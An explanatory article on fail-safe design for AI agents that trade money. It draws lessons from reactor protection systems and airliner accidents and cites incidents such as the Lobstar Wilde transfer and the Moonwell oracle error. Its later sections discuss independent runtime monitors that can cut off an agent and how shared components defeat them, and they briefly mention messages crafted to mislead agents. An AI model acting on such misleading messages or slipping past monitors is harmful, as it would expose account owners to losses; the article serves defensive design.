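# Fail-safe design and graceful degradation for AI agents that manage capital

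## What does it mean for an agent that manages money to fail safely?

An AI agent that manages capital is a program in which a language model chooses financial transactions and ordinary software carries them out through a connection to a brokerage account, an exchange or a cryptocurrency wallet. Like all software, it sometimes fails, for example when a data feed freezes, a connection drops, or prices move further than its developers allowed for in testing. Fail-safe design means deciding in advance what a system will do when something goes wrong, so that the failure causes little or no further harm. A railway signal, for instance, is traditionally designed to turn red when it fails, which stops the trains. Trading software has no equally obvious safe state, because the orders, holdings and debts it leaves behind when it stops continue to gain or lose value.

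An accident on 22 February 2026 shows how little time there can be to react. An agent called Lobstar Wilde tried to send a stranger a few hundred dollars' worth of a cryptocurrency and sent its entire holding instead. Its developer, Nik Pash, had launched it days earlier on OpenClaw, a framework for building agents, and had given it a social media account and a wallet holding $50,000. His post-mortem, *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, published under his online name pashpashpash, traces the loss to a crash some hours earlier.

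Strangers had created a token in the agent's name and credited its wallet with 5% of the supply, about 52 million tokens. The agent regularly bought small amounts of this token and gave them to people who begged in its replies. Then a malformed message, containing a tool name longer than the 200 characters that the model's provider accepts, entered its conversation record. The provider rejected every request containing that record, which stopped the agent for more than six hours. To protect against lost memory, OpenClaw prompts the model to write important facts to disk when a conversation grows too long, then summarises the rest. But a crash doesn't trigger that routine, and the summary itself needs a working call to the model, so Pash started a new session. The agent's files survived, and it reread its old exchanges and resumed giving away tokens, but it did not recover the state of its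 wallet. When the next person begged for 4 SOL (about $320), the agent bought about $300 of the token and checked its balance only afterwards. It mistook all 52 million tokens for the ones it had just bought, and sent them.

Estimates of the damage vary. Pash put it at $450,000, SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed* at about $441,000, and Sikder (2026), in *AI Crypto Bot “Accidentally” Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet*, at roughly $250,000. Explanations of the cause also differ. Sikder reported a day later that the bot had sent 1,000 times the intended number of tokens, which is about as consistent with Pash's account as with a misplaced decimal point. Finder, a consumer finance site, blamed a misread instruction. Pash's account is the most detailed and draws on the agent's logs, though he also built the agent.

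On any of these accounts, the transfer was final before a person could respond. Nobody can recall a confirmed transfer on a blockchain, and the recipient had sold the tokens within about fifteen minutes. A kill switch, which stops an agent from trading, would have been no use, but a fixed cap of $500 per transfer, enforced by the wallet software, would have helped. Finder doubts that spending limits could have helped, partly because the error took only seconds, but a cap applies before the transfer and doesn't require anyone to react. The loss came after the restart, when everything appeared to work again, and not during the six hours when the agent was broken.

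### The agent loop

The agent loop, the round of steps an agent repeats as it works, shows where such a cap sits. An ordinary program, called the framework, first collects prices, news, the account balance and notes from earlier rounds. It combines these into one long text and sends it to the language model, which often runs on another company's servers. The model reasons through the text and returns more text, which can include a tool call. A tool call gives the name of a function and the values to fill in, such as an order to buy 100 shares at no more than $50 each. The framework passes the call to the broker or the wallet, adds the reply (accepted, rejected or partly executed) to the text, and begins the next round.

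In this arrangement the language model decides what to buy, how much and when, and whether the last result fits the plan. Ordinary code starts the agent on a schedule, proves its identity to the broker, enforces any limits someone has set, and stores and trims the conversation. Engineers can test this code against a specification and expect it to behave the same way tomorrow. They can't test the model in the same way, because its output may change with the wording of a news item and no one can list its possible answers in advance. In the Lobstar Wilde case, the code correctly executed a wrong number that the model had supplied.

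Professional trading systems usually divide the work differently. The Financial Markets Standards Board (FMSB), an industry body for wholesale markets, interviewed its members, and its *AI in Trading* (2026) describes a typical algorithm, which spreads a large order over the day to get close to the average market price. An AI model forecasts prices and volumes. Conventional code then splits the order, times the pieces and sends them. Limits on price, order size and total position sit outside the AI layer, and every order has to pass them before it reaches the market.

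### Who uses such agents, and for what

Retail use is growing fast from a very small base. The American broker Robinhood opened its accounts to customers' agents in May 2026. According to The Information, the customer links an AI model to a dedicated account, and the agent can then trade a set sum without a human approving each transaction. For the second quarter, Robinhood reported nearly 100,000 such accounts holding over $100 million. By early October, according to finanzen.at's *Would You Let an AI Agent Trade Crypto for You?* (2026), more than 150,000 customers had opened one, and their agents were making nearly 30 million calls a day to the broker's tools, though not every call is necessarily a trade. On the late-October earnings call, according to a Chinese transcript, 金融界's *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026), the chief executive announced that customers can now run an agent inside the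 app, with no outside software, and put the assets at over $250 million. That is very roughly $1,700 an account. Robinhood (2026) counted 28.9 million funded customers and $383 billion in assets at the end of October, so agents managed less than 0.1% of the money on the platform. All these figures are the company's own. Finder lists four more firms that launched trading agents for retail customers in 2026: Public, SoFi, Coinbase and Webull.

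Firms report much more cautious use. *AI adoption and trends in securities markets* (2026), from the European Union's securities regulator, ESMA, covers 836 uses of AI, most of them for drafting, data processing, coding and internal assistance. Ten were for algorithmic trading and three for high-frequency trading. Agentic systems made up 17% of the cases, mostly for internal use, and firms classed 5% of all cases as highly autonomous, with no human in the loop. FMSB's practitioners likewise said that no AI in their trading runs with full autonomy, and that they knew of no generative AI placing trades directly. In her June speech *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026) told central bankers that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research. Her source is the FMSB review, so the speech adds the Bank of England's endorsement but no new evidence.

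FMSB published in February, three months before Robinhood's launch, and was writing about wholesale trading. Its reassurance does not apply to retail customers whose language models write the orders themselves. Retail sums are tiny by comparison, but retail trading gives general-purpose models the most direct control over money.

### One small account

Stopping such an agent is hard mostly because of a few features of ordinary finance. Suppose, for example, that an account holds $10,000 of the owner's cash and the agent trades a single stock priced at $50 a share.

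An agent sends an order to buy 100 shares. The order is open until the exchange has executed or cancelled all of it. If 60 shares trade, the account has a position of 60 shares (a position is what an account holds or owes in an asset) and an open order for the other 40, which can still execute an hour later whether or not the agent is running. Settlement is the exchange of shares for money, and in the United States it happens one business day after the trade. On a blockchain, it usually happens within seconds or minutes of the trade.

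An agent that uses leverage, or borrowed money, could add a $10,000 loan from the broker to the owner's $10,000 and buy 400 shares at $50. If the price then falls to $45, the shares lose 10% of their value, but the owner loses 20% of their own money. Brokers protect their loans by requiring the owner's stake to stay above some fraction of the position's value, such as 30%. At $35, the shares are worth $14,000 and the debt is still $10,000, so the owner's stake is $4,000, or 28.6%. The broker then issues a margin call, a demand for more money, in this case $200. If no one answers, which could happen if the agent has crashed, the broker may sell shares from the account at whatever price the market offers.

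A short seller borrows shares and sells them, hoping to buy them back for less. If the agent shorts 100 shares at $50, the account receives $5,000 and owes 100 shares. If the price rises to $80, buying them back costs $8,000 and the loss is $3,000. The potential loss is unlimited because the price can rise without limit, so a forgotten short position is worse than a forgotten holding.

Closing positions also costs money. An agent that sells everything in an emergency may face market impact, the adverse price change caused by one's own buying or selling. In an extreme case, the stranger who received Lobstar Wilde's tokens got around $40,000 for tokens with a paper value of $441,000, according to SolanaFloor, probably because there were too few buyers for so many at once.

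### The vocabulary of failure

Safety engineers have terms for the different ways in which a system can break, and these carry over to a trading account fairly directly.

| Term | Meaning | Example from a trading account |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fail-safe | A failure leads to a state that does little or no further harm | The agent's connection drops and the broker cancels its open orders, so that nothing executes unwatched |
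| Fail-stop | A failed component halts, and other components can detect this | The agent crashes, its regular "alive" signal ends, and an alarm reaches the owner within a minute |
| Fail-silent | A failed component delivers nothing more, and gives no notice of it | The price feed goes dead and $50 stays on record as the latest price for an hour |
| Fail-operational | The system keeps performing its essential function after a failure, because stopping would itself be dangerous | The agent fails while the account is short 100 shares, and a simple backup program goes on watching the price and buys the shares back at $60 |
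| Graceful degradation | The system gives up functions in a planned order as faults accumulate, instead of failing all at once | Without its news feed the agent opens no new positions; if it loses the price feed too, it only cancels orders |
| Operating envelope | The range of inputs and conditions for which developers designed and tested the agent | The developer tested on large American shares in daytime trading, so a thinly traded token at three in the morning lies outside |
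| Safe state | A condition in which the remaining risk is acceptable for a stated length of time without action by the agent | An account with 200 shares, no loan and no open orders can wait a week for its owner |

Fail-stop behaviour alone does not make an account safe. If the agent in the leveraged account halts cleanly and reports it, the account still has its loan and still faces a margin call at $35. Whether the account is in a safe state depends on how long it must wait and how far the price may move during that time. It is harder to say what counts as acceptable for this account than for one holding 200 shares without debt.

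Lobstar Wilde's crash was close to fail-silent. The framework kept a heartbeat, a regular sign of activity, but Pash learned of the crash only when he happened to check and saw that the heartbeat had not updated for six hours. An alarm on the heartbeat would have made the same crash fail-stop. The mistaken transfer was neither, because the agent kept running and issued a valid command with the wrong amount. Language models are prone to this kind of failure because they tend to return fluent, well-formed output whether or not the facts behind it are right. The absence of an error message is therefore weak evidence that nothing has gone wrong.

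### The agent, its inputs and the market

Suppose the agent with 400 shares suddenly orders the sale of all of them. The fault may lie in the agent, if a restart erased its record of why it bought them or the model confused two accounts. It may lie in the inputs, if the feed delivered a price of $5.00 instead of the true $50.00 and the agent responded sensibly to the wrong price. Or the price may really have dropped to $35, in which case the software and data are both in order, but the market has entered conditions the developer never tested.

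The same order can come from a faulty agent, a bad price feed or a changed market, and each calls for a different response. A faulty agent should lose its authority to trade. An agent with a bad feed should stop acting on that price until a second source confirms it. In a changed market, neither a restart nor a second feed helps, because every component is working as designed. Lobstar Wilde was a faulty agent, because its balance of 52 million tokens was accurate but it had lost its record of where they came from. The line between a faulty agent and a bad feed is not always so clear, since the model receives the agent's memory as text, just as it receives prices.

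Market trouble can be hard to see. The Los Angeles Times article *AI day traders seemed like the future. Then the losses started* describes how a software engineer named Jake Nesler spent two and a half weeks teaching an agent his approach to trading, then ran it on a simulated account with $100,000. Over 30 days it returned about 7%, against roughly 4.5% for the S&P 500 index, with falls of up to 22% along the way. He also gave it about $30 of real money for Kalshi, an exchange for bets on future events. It did badly on sports. On brackets for the price of Bitcoin, it won about 60% of its trades but eventually lost everything. An agent can win most of its trades and still lose money without malfunctioning. A contract that costs 70 cents and pays a dollar earns 30 cents when it wins and loses 70 when it doesn't, so at a 60% success rate the average result is 0.6 × 30 − 0.4 × 70, a loss of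 10 cents per contract. The article does not give the prices Nesler's agent paid, but with prices like these, a monitor that counted only winning trades would have shown nothing wrong until the money was gone.

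## What do reactors and aircraft do when something fails?

Nuclear plants and airliners had to cope with frozen readings, dead connections and untested conditions long before software managed money. Nuclear engineers can usually stop a reactor's chain reaction within seconds, though some danger remains. An aircraft can't safely stop until it lands, so its designers make sure it can keep flying with whatever still works. An account with a loan or a short position resembles both in some ways.

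### How a protection system stops a reactor

A reactor produces heat through a chain reaction, in which splitting uranium atoms release neutrons that split more atoms. Control rods absorb neutrons, and inserting the rods fully into the core stops the chain reaction. Engineers call the emergency insertion of all the rods a scram or a reactor trip. More generally, a trip is the automatic activation of a protective mechanism, and a spurious trip is one that occurs when there is no real danger.

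In a typical pressurised-water reactor, the most common type, a trip runs as follows:

1. Sensors measure neutron levels, temperature, pressure, water level and coolant flow. Most quantities have three or four sensors, each in a separate channel with its own wiring and power supply.
2. An electronic switch in each channel compares the reading with a fixed limit. It passes a current as long as the reading is acceptable and stops the current when the reading crosses the limit.
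3. Voting logic counts the channels whose current has stopped. If two out of four have stopped for the same quantity, the logic removes the voltage that keeps the trip breakers closed.
4. The breakers open and cut the power to the electromagnetic mechanisms that hold the rods above the core.
5. The rods fall under gravity and are fully inserted within two or three seconds.

The alarm signal is the absence of a current, so a cut cable, blown fuse or blackout has the same effect as a genuine alarm. Boiling-water reactors can't use gravity to insert their control rods, because the rods enter from below. Instead, pressurized water drives the rods up, released by valves that open when they lose power.

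The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sets minimum requirements for reactor protection systems in its General Design Criteria. Under Criterion 20, protection must start automatically. Under Criterion 21, no single failure may disable it, and staff must be able to test each channel while the reactor runs. Criterion 22 requires redundant channels to be independent, so that natural disasters, maintenance and accidents don't disable them all at once. It also says designers should use different components and operating principles as far as is practical. More detailed requirements come from two engineering standards, IEEE 279 and IEEE 603, which NRC rules make binding on plants depending partly on when each plant was licensed.

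Criterion 24 requires a plant's protection system to be separate from its control system. The control system continually adjusts power, pressure and water level, while the protection system only shuts the reactor down and starts emergency equipment. The two may share some parts, but if a shared part fails, the remaining protection system must still meet every requirement for reliability, redundancy and independence.

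Suppose the controller for a plant's water supply reads one of the four level sensors that the protection system also uses. If that sensor sticks at a high reading, the controller cuts the supply and the real level falls, while the stuck sensor still reads high. The other three sensors must still satisfy Criterion 21, so they have to cope with one more failure. After that failure, two good sensors remain, and two low readings are enough to trip the reactor. If the plant had started with three sensors, only one good one would remain and the rods would stay up.

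### A safe state, or some other defined basis

Criterion 23 requires the protection system to fail into a safe state, or into one "demonstrated to be acceptable on some other defined basis", if it loses its connections, electricity or compressed air, or if fire, steam, water or radiation reaches it. Rods that drop when the power fails are the simplest way to meet this requirement, because they stop the chain reaction and a reactor is almost always safer without one.

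Other equipment has no such obvious safe direction in which to fail. In a common American design, the circuits that start a water spray inside the containment building, the thick shell around the reactor, need power to act. If they worked like the rod circuits, a loss of power could needlessly drench the equipment inside. The designers accept that a channel without power can't signal for the spray, and they rely on redundant channels and power supplies instead. The alternative wording in Criterion 23 allows this choice, but the designer has to state the basis on which the failed state is acceptable and demonstrate that the state meets it.

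### Voting, and what undoes it

A channel can miss a real danger or trip when there is none. With a single sensor, a designer can usually reduce one of these errors only by accepting more of the other, but voting among several sensors can reduce both.

Suppose that each channel misses 1% of real dangers and trips on 1% of the occasions when nothing is wrong, and that the channels fail independently. Two-out-of-three voting misses a danger only if at least two channels miss it:

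3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003, or 0.03%

The same sum gives the rate of spurious trips. Two-out-of-four voting misses a danger only if at least three channels miss it:

4 × 0.01³ × 0.99 + 0.01⁴ ≈ 0.000004, or 0.0004%

A spurious trip still takes only two wrong votes, and four channels contain six possible pairs, so the rate is roughly 6 × 0.01², or 0.06%.

| Votes needed for a trip | Misses, independent channels | Spurious trips, independent channels | Misses, if a tenth have a common cause |
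| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 of 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 1 of 2 | 0.01% | 2% | 0.11% |
| 2 of 2 | 2% | 0.01% | 1.9% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.03% | 0.03% | 0.12% |
| 2 of 4 | 0.0004% | 0.06% | 0.10% |

The last column includes common-cause failures, in which one cause, such as a flood or an error in shared software, disables several supposedly independent components together. Its figures are for a system in which a tenth of each channel's misses come from causes that affect every channel at once. These failures alone make the system miss 0.1% of dangers, however many channels it has. Two-out-of-four voting then misses about 250 times as many dangers as the independent calculation predicts, and the fourth channel adds very little. Even if the common share is only 1%, the system misses about 0.01% of dangers, or roughly 26 times the independent figure.

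On 25 February 1983, the sensors and voting logic at the Salem plant in New Jersey signaled a trip, but both trip breakers stuck for the same reason. The mechanism inside each breaker that should have opened it when the voltage disappeared did not move freely. An operator tripped the reactor by hand about 30 seconds later.

The NRC counts several failures from one occurrence as a single failure, so a protection system that one event can disable does not satisfy Criterion 21. If a single cause disables two channels of a safety system, the plant must also report it within 60 days of discovering it. But the introduction to the criteria still lists "systematic, nonrandom, concurrent failures" of redundant elements as needing further requirements.

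If a single cause can disable every copy of a component, adding more copies doesn't help much, but adding a different kind of component may. Criterion 26 therefore requires two independent systems for controlling the chain reaction, based on different principles. One must use control rods. In pressurised-water reactors, the other usually adds boron, which absorbs neutrons, to the cooling water.

### The heat that remains

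The chain reaction stops almost at once when the rods are in, but the core goes on producing heat. Splitting uranium leaves behind unstable atoms, which release energy as they decay, and control rods have no effect on this. The Way-Wigner approximation estimates the decay heat P as a share of the power P₀ before shutdown:

P / P₀ ≈ 0.066 × [t^(−0.2) − (t + T)^(−0.2)]

Here t is the number of seconds since shutdown and T is the number of seconds the reactor had been running. After a year at power, the decay heat is about 6% of full power one second after shutdown, 1% after an hour and 0.5% after a day. For a reactor producing 2,400 megawatts of heat at full power, 0.5% is more than 11 megawatts, enough to boil away about four litres of water every second. Criterion 34 therefore requires a system that removes this heat even after a single failure, with power from either the grid or the plant's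 own generators.

When a magnitude 9 earthquake struck off the coast of Japan on 11 March 2011, the three reactors running at the Fukushima Daiichi plant shut down automatically. The earthquake cut off the grid supply, and the emergency diesel generators started as planned. About 50 minutes later, a tsunami roughly 14 metres high reached the plant, whose designers had allowed for less than 6. The water disabled nearly all the generators, much of the switchgear and, in some units, the batteries, so the same earthquake had caused the loss of both the grid supply and its backup. Cooling failed, and the fuel in all three reactors melted over the following days.

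Unit 1's emergency cooler bears on Criterion 23. It condensed steam and let the water flow back to the reactor without pumps. Its control logic treated a loss of battery power as a possible pipe break and signaled its valves to close, so that radioactive steam could not escape. The valves probably closed, at least partly, when unit 1 had almost no other means of cooling. Closing them would have been right for a leak, but with no leak and no power, it removed the cooling that the reactor most needed.

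### Why an aircraft has to keep flying

An airliner at cruising height has no safe shutdown comparable to dropping a reactor's control rods. The nearest runway may be an hour or more away, and the crew needs working flight controls until the aircraft has landed. Essential flight controls are therefore fail-operational, meaning they keep working after a failure.

Automatic landing systems can be fail-passive or fail-operational. When a fail-passive system fails, it disconnects without pushing the aircraft off course, and the pilot has to finish the landing or climb away. The pilot must be able to see enough to do this, so the crew decides whether to continue when the aircraft reaches a minimum height, typically 50 feet, which is about four seconds before touchdown at a normal rate of descent. In thicker fog a pilot could not take over by sight, so the aircraft needs a fail-operational system,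 which has enough redundant channels to complete the landing after one fails. A fail-passive system can be simpler, but it depends on a pilot being ready to take over.

Airbus designs its flight controls to lose functions in a planned order. On a fly-by-wire aircraft such as the A330, the pilot's sidestick sends electrical signals to computers, which move the control surfaces. The rules that turn these signals into movements are called control laws. BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), from France's air accident investigators, describes them as follows:

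| Control law | What the sidestick controls | What protects the aircraft |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Normal | The forces of a climb or dive, and the rate of roll | Automatic limits on pitch, bank, structural load, speed and angle of attack |
| Alternate | The same in a climb or dive; in one version, the roll surfaces directly | Fewer limits and none on angle of attack, but a stall warning |
| Direct | The positions of the control surfaces | No automatic limits, but a stall warning |

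The angle of attack is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If it becomes too large, the wing stalls, meaning it loses much of its lift. In normal law, the A330's flight computers prevent a stall even if the pilot pulls the stick fully back. This protection needs accurate measurements, so the computers turn it off when they can't rely on the data.

For airspeed, the computers normally use the median of three measurements. If one differs too much from the others, they reject it and average the remaining two. If those two then differ too much, the computers reject both and change to alternate law. They also change to alternate law if the voted speed falls by more than 30 knots within one second.

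### Qantas 72: two bad readings 1.2 seconds apart

On 7 October 2008, Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330 with 315 people on board, was cruising at 37,000 feet in clear weather when its nose suddenly dropped. The drop threw almost everyone not wearing a seat belt to the ceiling. At least 119 people were injured, 12 of them seriously.

The Australian Transport Safety Bureau took three years to explain the accident. According to its report, *In-flight upset* (2011), one of the aircraft's three air data units began sending brief, wildly wrong values two minutes before the accident. The flight control computers had a filter against such values, but two got through because of their timing.

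For angle of attack, Airbus used the average of sensor 1, on the left side of the fuselage, and sensor 2, on the right, and added other safeguards. It did not use the median of all three sensors, which ignores any single wrong value, because two of them sit close together on the right. When the aircraft slips sideways, both may be wrong in the same way and outvote the correct sensor on the left.

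The computers compared all three sensors 25 times a second and rejected any that strayed from the median for more than one second. As soon as sensor 1 or sensor 2 strayed, the computers used the last good value for 1.2 seconds. They then accepted the average of the current readings for one sample, without comparing the sensors or applying the usual limit on how fast the value could change.

The first spike, lasting less than one second, started the hold without getting the sensor rejected. Another spike was present when the hold ended. In Airbus's simulation of the accident, sensor 1 gave 50.6 degrees while sensor 2 gave a correct 2.3, and their average, about 26 degrees, went straight into the calculation. Two protective functions together pushed the nose down, which would have been the right response if the aircraft had really been at 26 degrees. For nearly two seconds, the captain's sidestick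 had no effect.

The redundant computers did not prevent this. Each had two channels that checked each other. Different teams wrote the software for the two channels, but they worked from the same specification. The channels disagreed briefly because they sampled the data at slightly different moments, and control passed to another computer. That computer ran the same algorithm, and the aircraft dived again less than three minutes after the first dive. The second dive was milder, and during it the flight controls dropped to alternate law, which switched off one of the two protective functions that were pushing the nose down.

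The ATSB found that the failing unit had probably attached the value of one quantity to the label of another. Most of the spikes were within the permitted range, so a simple range check would have missed them. Lobstar Wilde's mistaken transfer began in much the same way, when the model mistook an accurate balance for something else.

No other A330 or A340 had dived in this way in over 28 million flight hours, and the design met its certification requirements, but the ATSB concluded that Airbus had not fully considered frequent spikes during development. The ATSB advised designers of critical functions to examine how a system treats different inputs in every mode, especially when it changes modes. The same fault occurred on another Qantas A330 that December, after Airbus had issued new instructions. The crew switched off the unit's air data after 28 seconds, which removed the risk of a dive.

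### Air France 447: what the automation left to the crew

Air France flight 447 was crossing the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on 1 June 2009, with 228 people on board, when ice crystals probably blocked its Pitot probes, the small tubes that measure airspeed. Voting among the probes' readings doesn't protect an aircraft when several probes ice up together. As the measured speeds diverged, the autopilot and automatic thrust control disconnected, and the flight controls changed to alternate law. Such blockages usually clear within a minute or two. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing everyone on board.

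The software had in effect detected the cause, because the check that triggered alternate law exists for events such as the icing of several probes. But BEA found that the pilots received no message that their speed readings were unreliable. Three seconds after the autopilot disconnected, the display showed a maximum speed but no minimum, which may have suggested that flying too fast was the main risk. The pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed, slowed and stalled.

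Other features of the automation may also have made the crew's task harder. An altitude alarm sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds between the disconnection and the main stall warning. The flight director, a pair of bars on the display that guide the pilot's steering, had disappeared with the speed data. It came back automatically when two speeds agreed again, but in a mode that guided the pilot toward a steady climb instead of the original altitude. BEA considers it likely that the bars influenced the pilot. He may also have assumed that the aircraft could not stall, which is true in normal law but not in alternate law.

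When the measured airspeed falls below 60 knots, the computers treat the angle-of-attack readings as invalid and silence the stall warning, partly to avoid false alarms. On this flight, the warning stopped while the aircraft was still stalled. Under such a rule, lowering the nose to recover from a stall can raise the measured airspeed and restart the warning.

The BEA also lists inappropriate control inputs and the crew's failure to recognise the stall among the causes, and earlier crews had flown through similar speed failures. The aircraft could still be flown in alternate law, but the change removed a protection just when the pilots had lost essential information, and left them to work out for themselves why it had happened.

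### What carries over to a trading account

Criterion 24 translates fairly directly. The agent corresponds to the plant's control system, and hard limits on orders and transfers correspond to its protection system. If the code that enforces a position limit reads the position from the agent's own notes, one wrong note can make both the agent and the limit fail, so the code should get the position from the broker. A runtime monitor, a separate component that watches the agent's inputs, actions and results and can cut off or replace its output, needs the same independence. A monitor that calls the same language model through the same provider can stop for the same reason as the agent. In the Lobstar Wilde case, the malformed record would have stopped any such monitor that included it in its own requests.

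Voting works for prices too. An agent that takes the median of three price feeds will ignore a single false price of $5.00 for a $50 share. However, the arithmetic in the table holds only if the feeds come from different sources. Three websites that copy one exchange's prices are effectively one feed. Running the same language model three times on the same text and taking the majority answer has a similar weakness, since a misleading text can produce the same mistake each time.

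When a feed fails, an aircraft like the one in the Qantas accident can reasonably hold its last good reading for 1.2 seconds. A trading agent could also hold its last good price briefly, but its developer has to decide when that price becomes too old and which checks the first new price must pass before the agent uses it.

A developer can also plan the order in which an agent loses its functions. This plan should cover the rules meant to protect the account, because they do harm when they act on false data. For example, if a stop-loss rule sells shares when the price falls below $40, a false price of $5.00 will trigger it, much as a false reading of 26 degrees triggered the dive over the Indian Ocean. The agent may then sell shares whose real price never fell below $40. When the price is in doubt, the rule should wait for confirmation from a second feed. A further lesson from Air France 447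 is that the agent should report each loss of function and its cause in a plain message, and should not restore a function in a different mode without notice.

A loan, short position or open order, like decay heat in a reactor, remains a risk after the agent has stopped, so someone or something must keep watching the price. A backup controller could do this. It would be a simple, well-tested program that takes over when the runtime monitor withdraws the agent's authority, as the F-16 fighter's ground-collision system briefly takes over from a pilot. After Fukushima, its designer would also want to give it its own power supply, connection and login. A sleeping owner can't fill this role, and is worse placed to take over than the pilots of Air France 447, who were in the cockpit.

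Most accounts with debts would need the alternative wording in Criterion 23, because neither keeping nor selling the position is safe in every case. In the leveraged account with 400 shares, for example, the price has to fall by about 29%, to just under $36, before the broker issues a margin call. A developer could argue that halting with the position in place is acceptable for one day if a fall that large within a day is sufficiently unlikely and someone will respond by then. This argument is a defined basis under Criterion 23, and other people can check it.

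### Where the comparison breaks down

An NRC review concluded that slightly more than half of the criteria could apply to reactors not cooled by ordinary water, while the rest needed changes or replacements. Fewer would probably apply to a brokerage account, which has much less in common with a water-cooled reactor than another reactor does.

Engineers can use known physics to calculate, years in advance, how much cooling a reactor core will need a day after shutdown. That need falls with time, so waiting makes the reactor easier to cool. No comparable formula predicts tomorrow's share price, and the uncertainty grows with time. If daily price changes are independent, the size of a typical move grows with the square root of the number of days, so a stock that typically moves 2% in a day moves about 10% in 25 trading days. This rule underestimates the move when a crisis makes daily changes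 larger. Waiting therefore gives a leveraged position more time to reach a margin call.

Under Criterion 11, the physics of a reactor's core must also tend to counteract a rapid rise in the chain reaction. Leveraged markets can instead amplify a fall in prices, because the fall forces some borrowers to sell, and their sales push prices down further.

The failures in these accidents were not deliberate. The spikes on Qantas 72 hit a 1.2-second gap in a filter by chance, which is why a single dive in 28 million flight hours counted as an acceptable rate. In a market, someone who finds a similar gap can exploit it repeatedly. If agents automatically sell a thinly traded token at a certain price, a trader may be able to push the price there and buy from them cheaply. People can also write messages designed to mislead any agent that reads them. A failure rate measured under ordinary conditions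 is therefore a poor guide to how an agent will perform against such people.

Finally, the rods in one reactor fall at the same speed even if a hundred other reactors are shutting down, but the result of a sale depends on what other traders are doing. Criterion 5 restricts the safety equipment that reactors may share, while a stock's sellers all depend on the same buyers. One agent can sell 400 shares of a large company with almost no market impact. If thousands of agents with the same model and limits try to sell at once, each gets a worse price.

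## How can an agent tell that its inputs or its market are out of bounds?

A halt or a backup program helps only if something detects the problem before the agent acts. A few lines of ordinary code can catch many broken feeds, and this code should run before the language model receives the data. Detecting changes in the market itself usually requires statistics, and recent tests on financial data suggest that some of the most popular statistical methods are least reliable in a crisis.

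### Four simple checks

The most basic check is whether a price has arrived at all and how old it is. Each price should carry the exchange's timestamp so that the framework can reject any price older than a set limit. The limit depends on the asset. A large American stock trades many times a second, so a price from a minute ago is suspicious, while a thinly traded token may go an hour without a trade. The framework can't rely on the time of arrival instead, because a broken relay can resend the same old price every second.

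A range check rejects prices that are zero, negative or too far from the last accepted price, for example more than 10% away. It would catch a false price of $5 for a $50 share, but would also reject some genuine prices. After a two-for-one stock split, a $50 share opens at about $25 and the account holds twice as many shares. If the price really falls by 15%, a naive check rejects the new price and every later one like it, because it still compares them with $50. The agent should therefore check a rejected price against another source and update the reference price if that source confirms the fall.

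An agent that compares price feeds needs a third feed to show which of two conflicting feeds is wrong. Feeds with different delays also diverge when prices move quickly, so a tolerance that works in a quiet market will set off false alarms in a fast one, even when every feed is working correctly.

The last simple check compares the positions and open orders in the agent's record with those in the broker's. A brief mismatch is normal while messages are in transit. If it lasts more than a few seconds, the agent should send no new orders until ordinary code has rebuilt its record from the broker's. Lobstar Wilde would have failed this check when it restarted, because its wallet held 52 million tokens that its notes did not account for. Its $300 purchase had bought only about 35,000 tokens, judging by the paper value of the whole holding.

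### A $2,200 token priced at $1.12

On 15 February 2026, Moonwell, a program that runs on blockchains and lends cryptocurrency against collateral, accepted a wrong price. If a borrower's collateral no longer covers the loan, anyone may liquidate it by repaying some of the debt and taking collateral in return. Bots compete to do this first. Moonwell accepts collateral including cbETH, a token that the exchange Coinbase issues against ether. At the time, one cbETH was worth about 1.12 ether, or roughly $2,200.

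Moonwell had just changed how it read prices, following a governance vote. According to Moonwell's account, as reported in Catenaa's *Moonwell Oracle Error Triggers $1.8M Bad Debt* (2026), the new setup should have multiplied the price of cbETH in ether by the price of ether in dollars, but it omitted the multiplication and treated 1.12 ether as $1.12. Bots could then repay about a dollar of debt and receive a token worth $2,200. They seized about 1,096 tokens, according to CoinDesk's *Moonwell's $1.12 nightmare* (2026). Those tokens were worth about $2.4 million at the true price. Moonwell had about $1.78 million of bad debt afterward.

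Most checks on the feed itself would have passed, because 1.12 was a correct ratio and only its unit was wrong, much like the mislabelled value on Qantas 72. But the dollar price had fallen by 99.95% in one step, so a 10% range check on the final figure or a comparison with any exchange would have stopped it. The check has to apply to the number the software acts on, after every conversion.

There was little time to intervene. Rekt's *MOONWELL* (2026), a scathing account from a cryptocurrency newsletter, reports that the episode lasted four minutes and that the tokens were gone by the time Moonwell's risk manager cut the borrowing limit. Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Moonwell lending protocol suffers $1.78 million loss after second oracle misconfiguration* counts the error as the second of its kind in four months, after one in November 2025 that left almost $3.7 million of bad debt, while Rekt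 counts three.

### How often a five-sigma rule trips

A fixed 10% band is crude because a calm stock and a volatile token need different limits. Many developers instead measure price moves in standard deviations, or sigmas, of the asset's usual moves. Suppose a rule trips when the price moves more than five sigma in either direction within a minute. The main American stock exchanges are open 390 minutes on a normal day and about 252 days a year, so checking once a minute means about 98,280 checks a year.

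If returns follow a normal distribution, the probability of a move that large is about 0.00000057 per check, so the rule trips about once every 18 trading years.

Unfortunately, Aich, Aich and Jain (2025), in *Temporal Conformal Prediction (TCP)*, are among many who note that financial returns have heavy tails, meaning that extreme moves are much more common than under a normal distribution. A simple stand-in is the Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom, rescaled to have the same variance. The probability of a move beyond five sigma is then

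1 − (2/π) × (arctan 5 + 5/26) ≈ 0.0032

With 390 checks a day, the rule trips about 1.3 times a day, more than 5,000 times as often as under a normal distribution with the same sigma. Large moves in real returns also tend to cluster, so some days would bring several trips and others none, but the average would stay the same.

Raising the limit reduces the number of trips only slowly. Under the same t distribution, a limit of about 15 sigma would still trip once a month, one of 35 sigma once a year, and one of 90 sigma once in 18 years. If a typical one-minute move is 0.1%, then 90 sigma is a 9% move in one minute, and a rule with that limit would miss most crashes. Three degrees of freedom is only illustrative, so a developer should count how often a proposed rule would have tripped on the asset's past data.

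A needless halt can be expensive, so it makes sense for the sensitive rule to trigger an inexpensive check first. After a five-sigma move, the agent could query a second feed, which costs almost nothing even several times a day. It would halt only if the feeds disagreed or it found other evidence of trouble.

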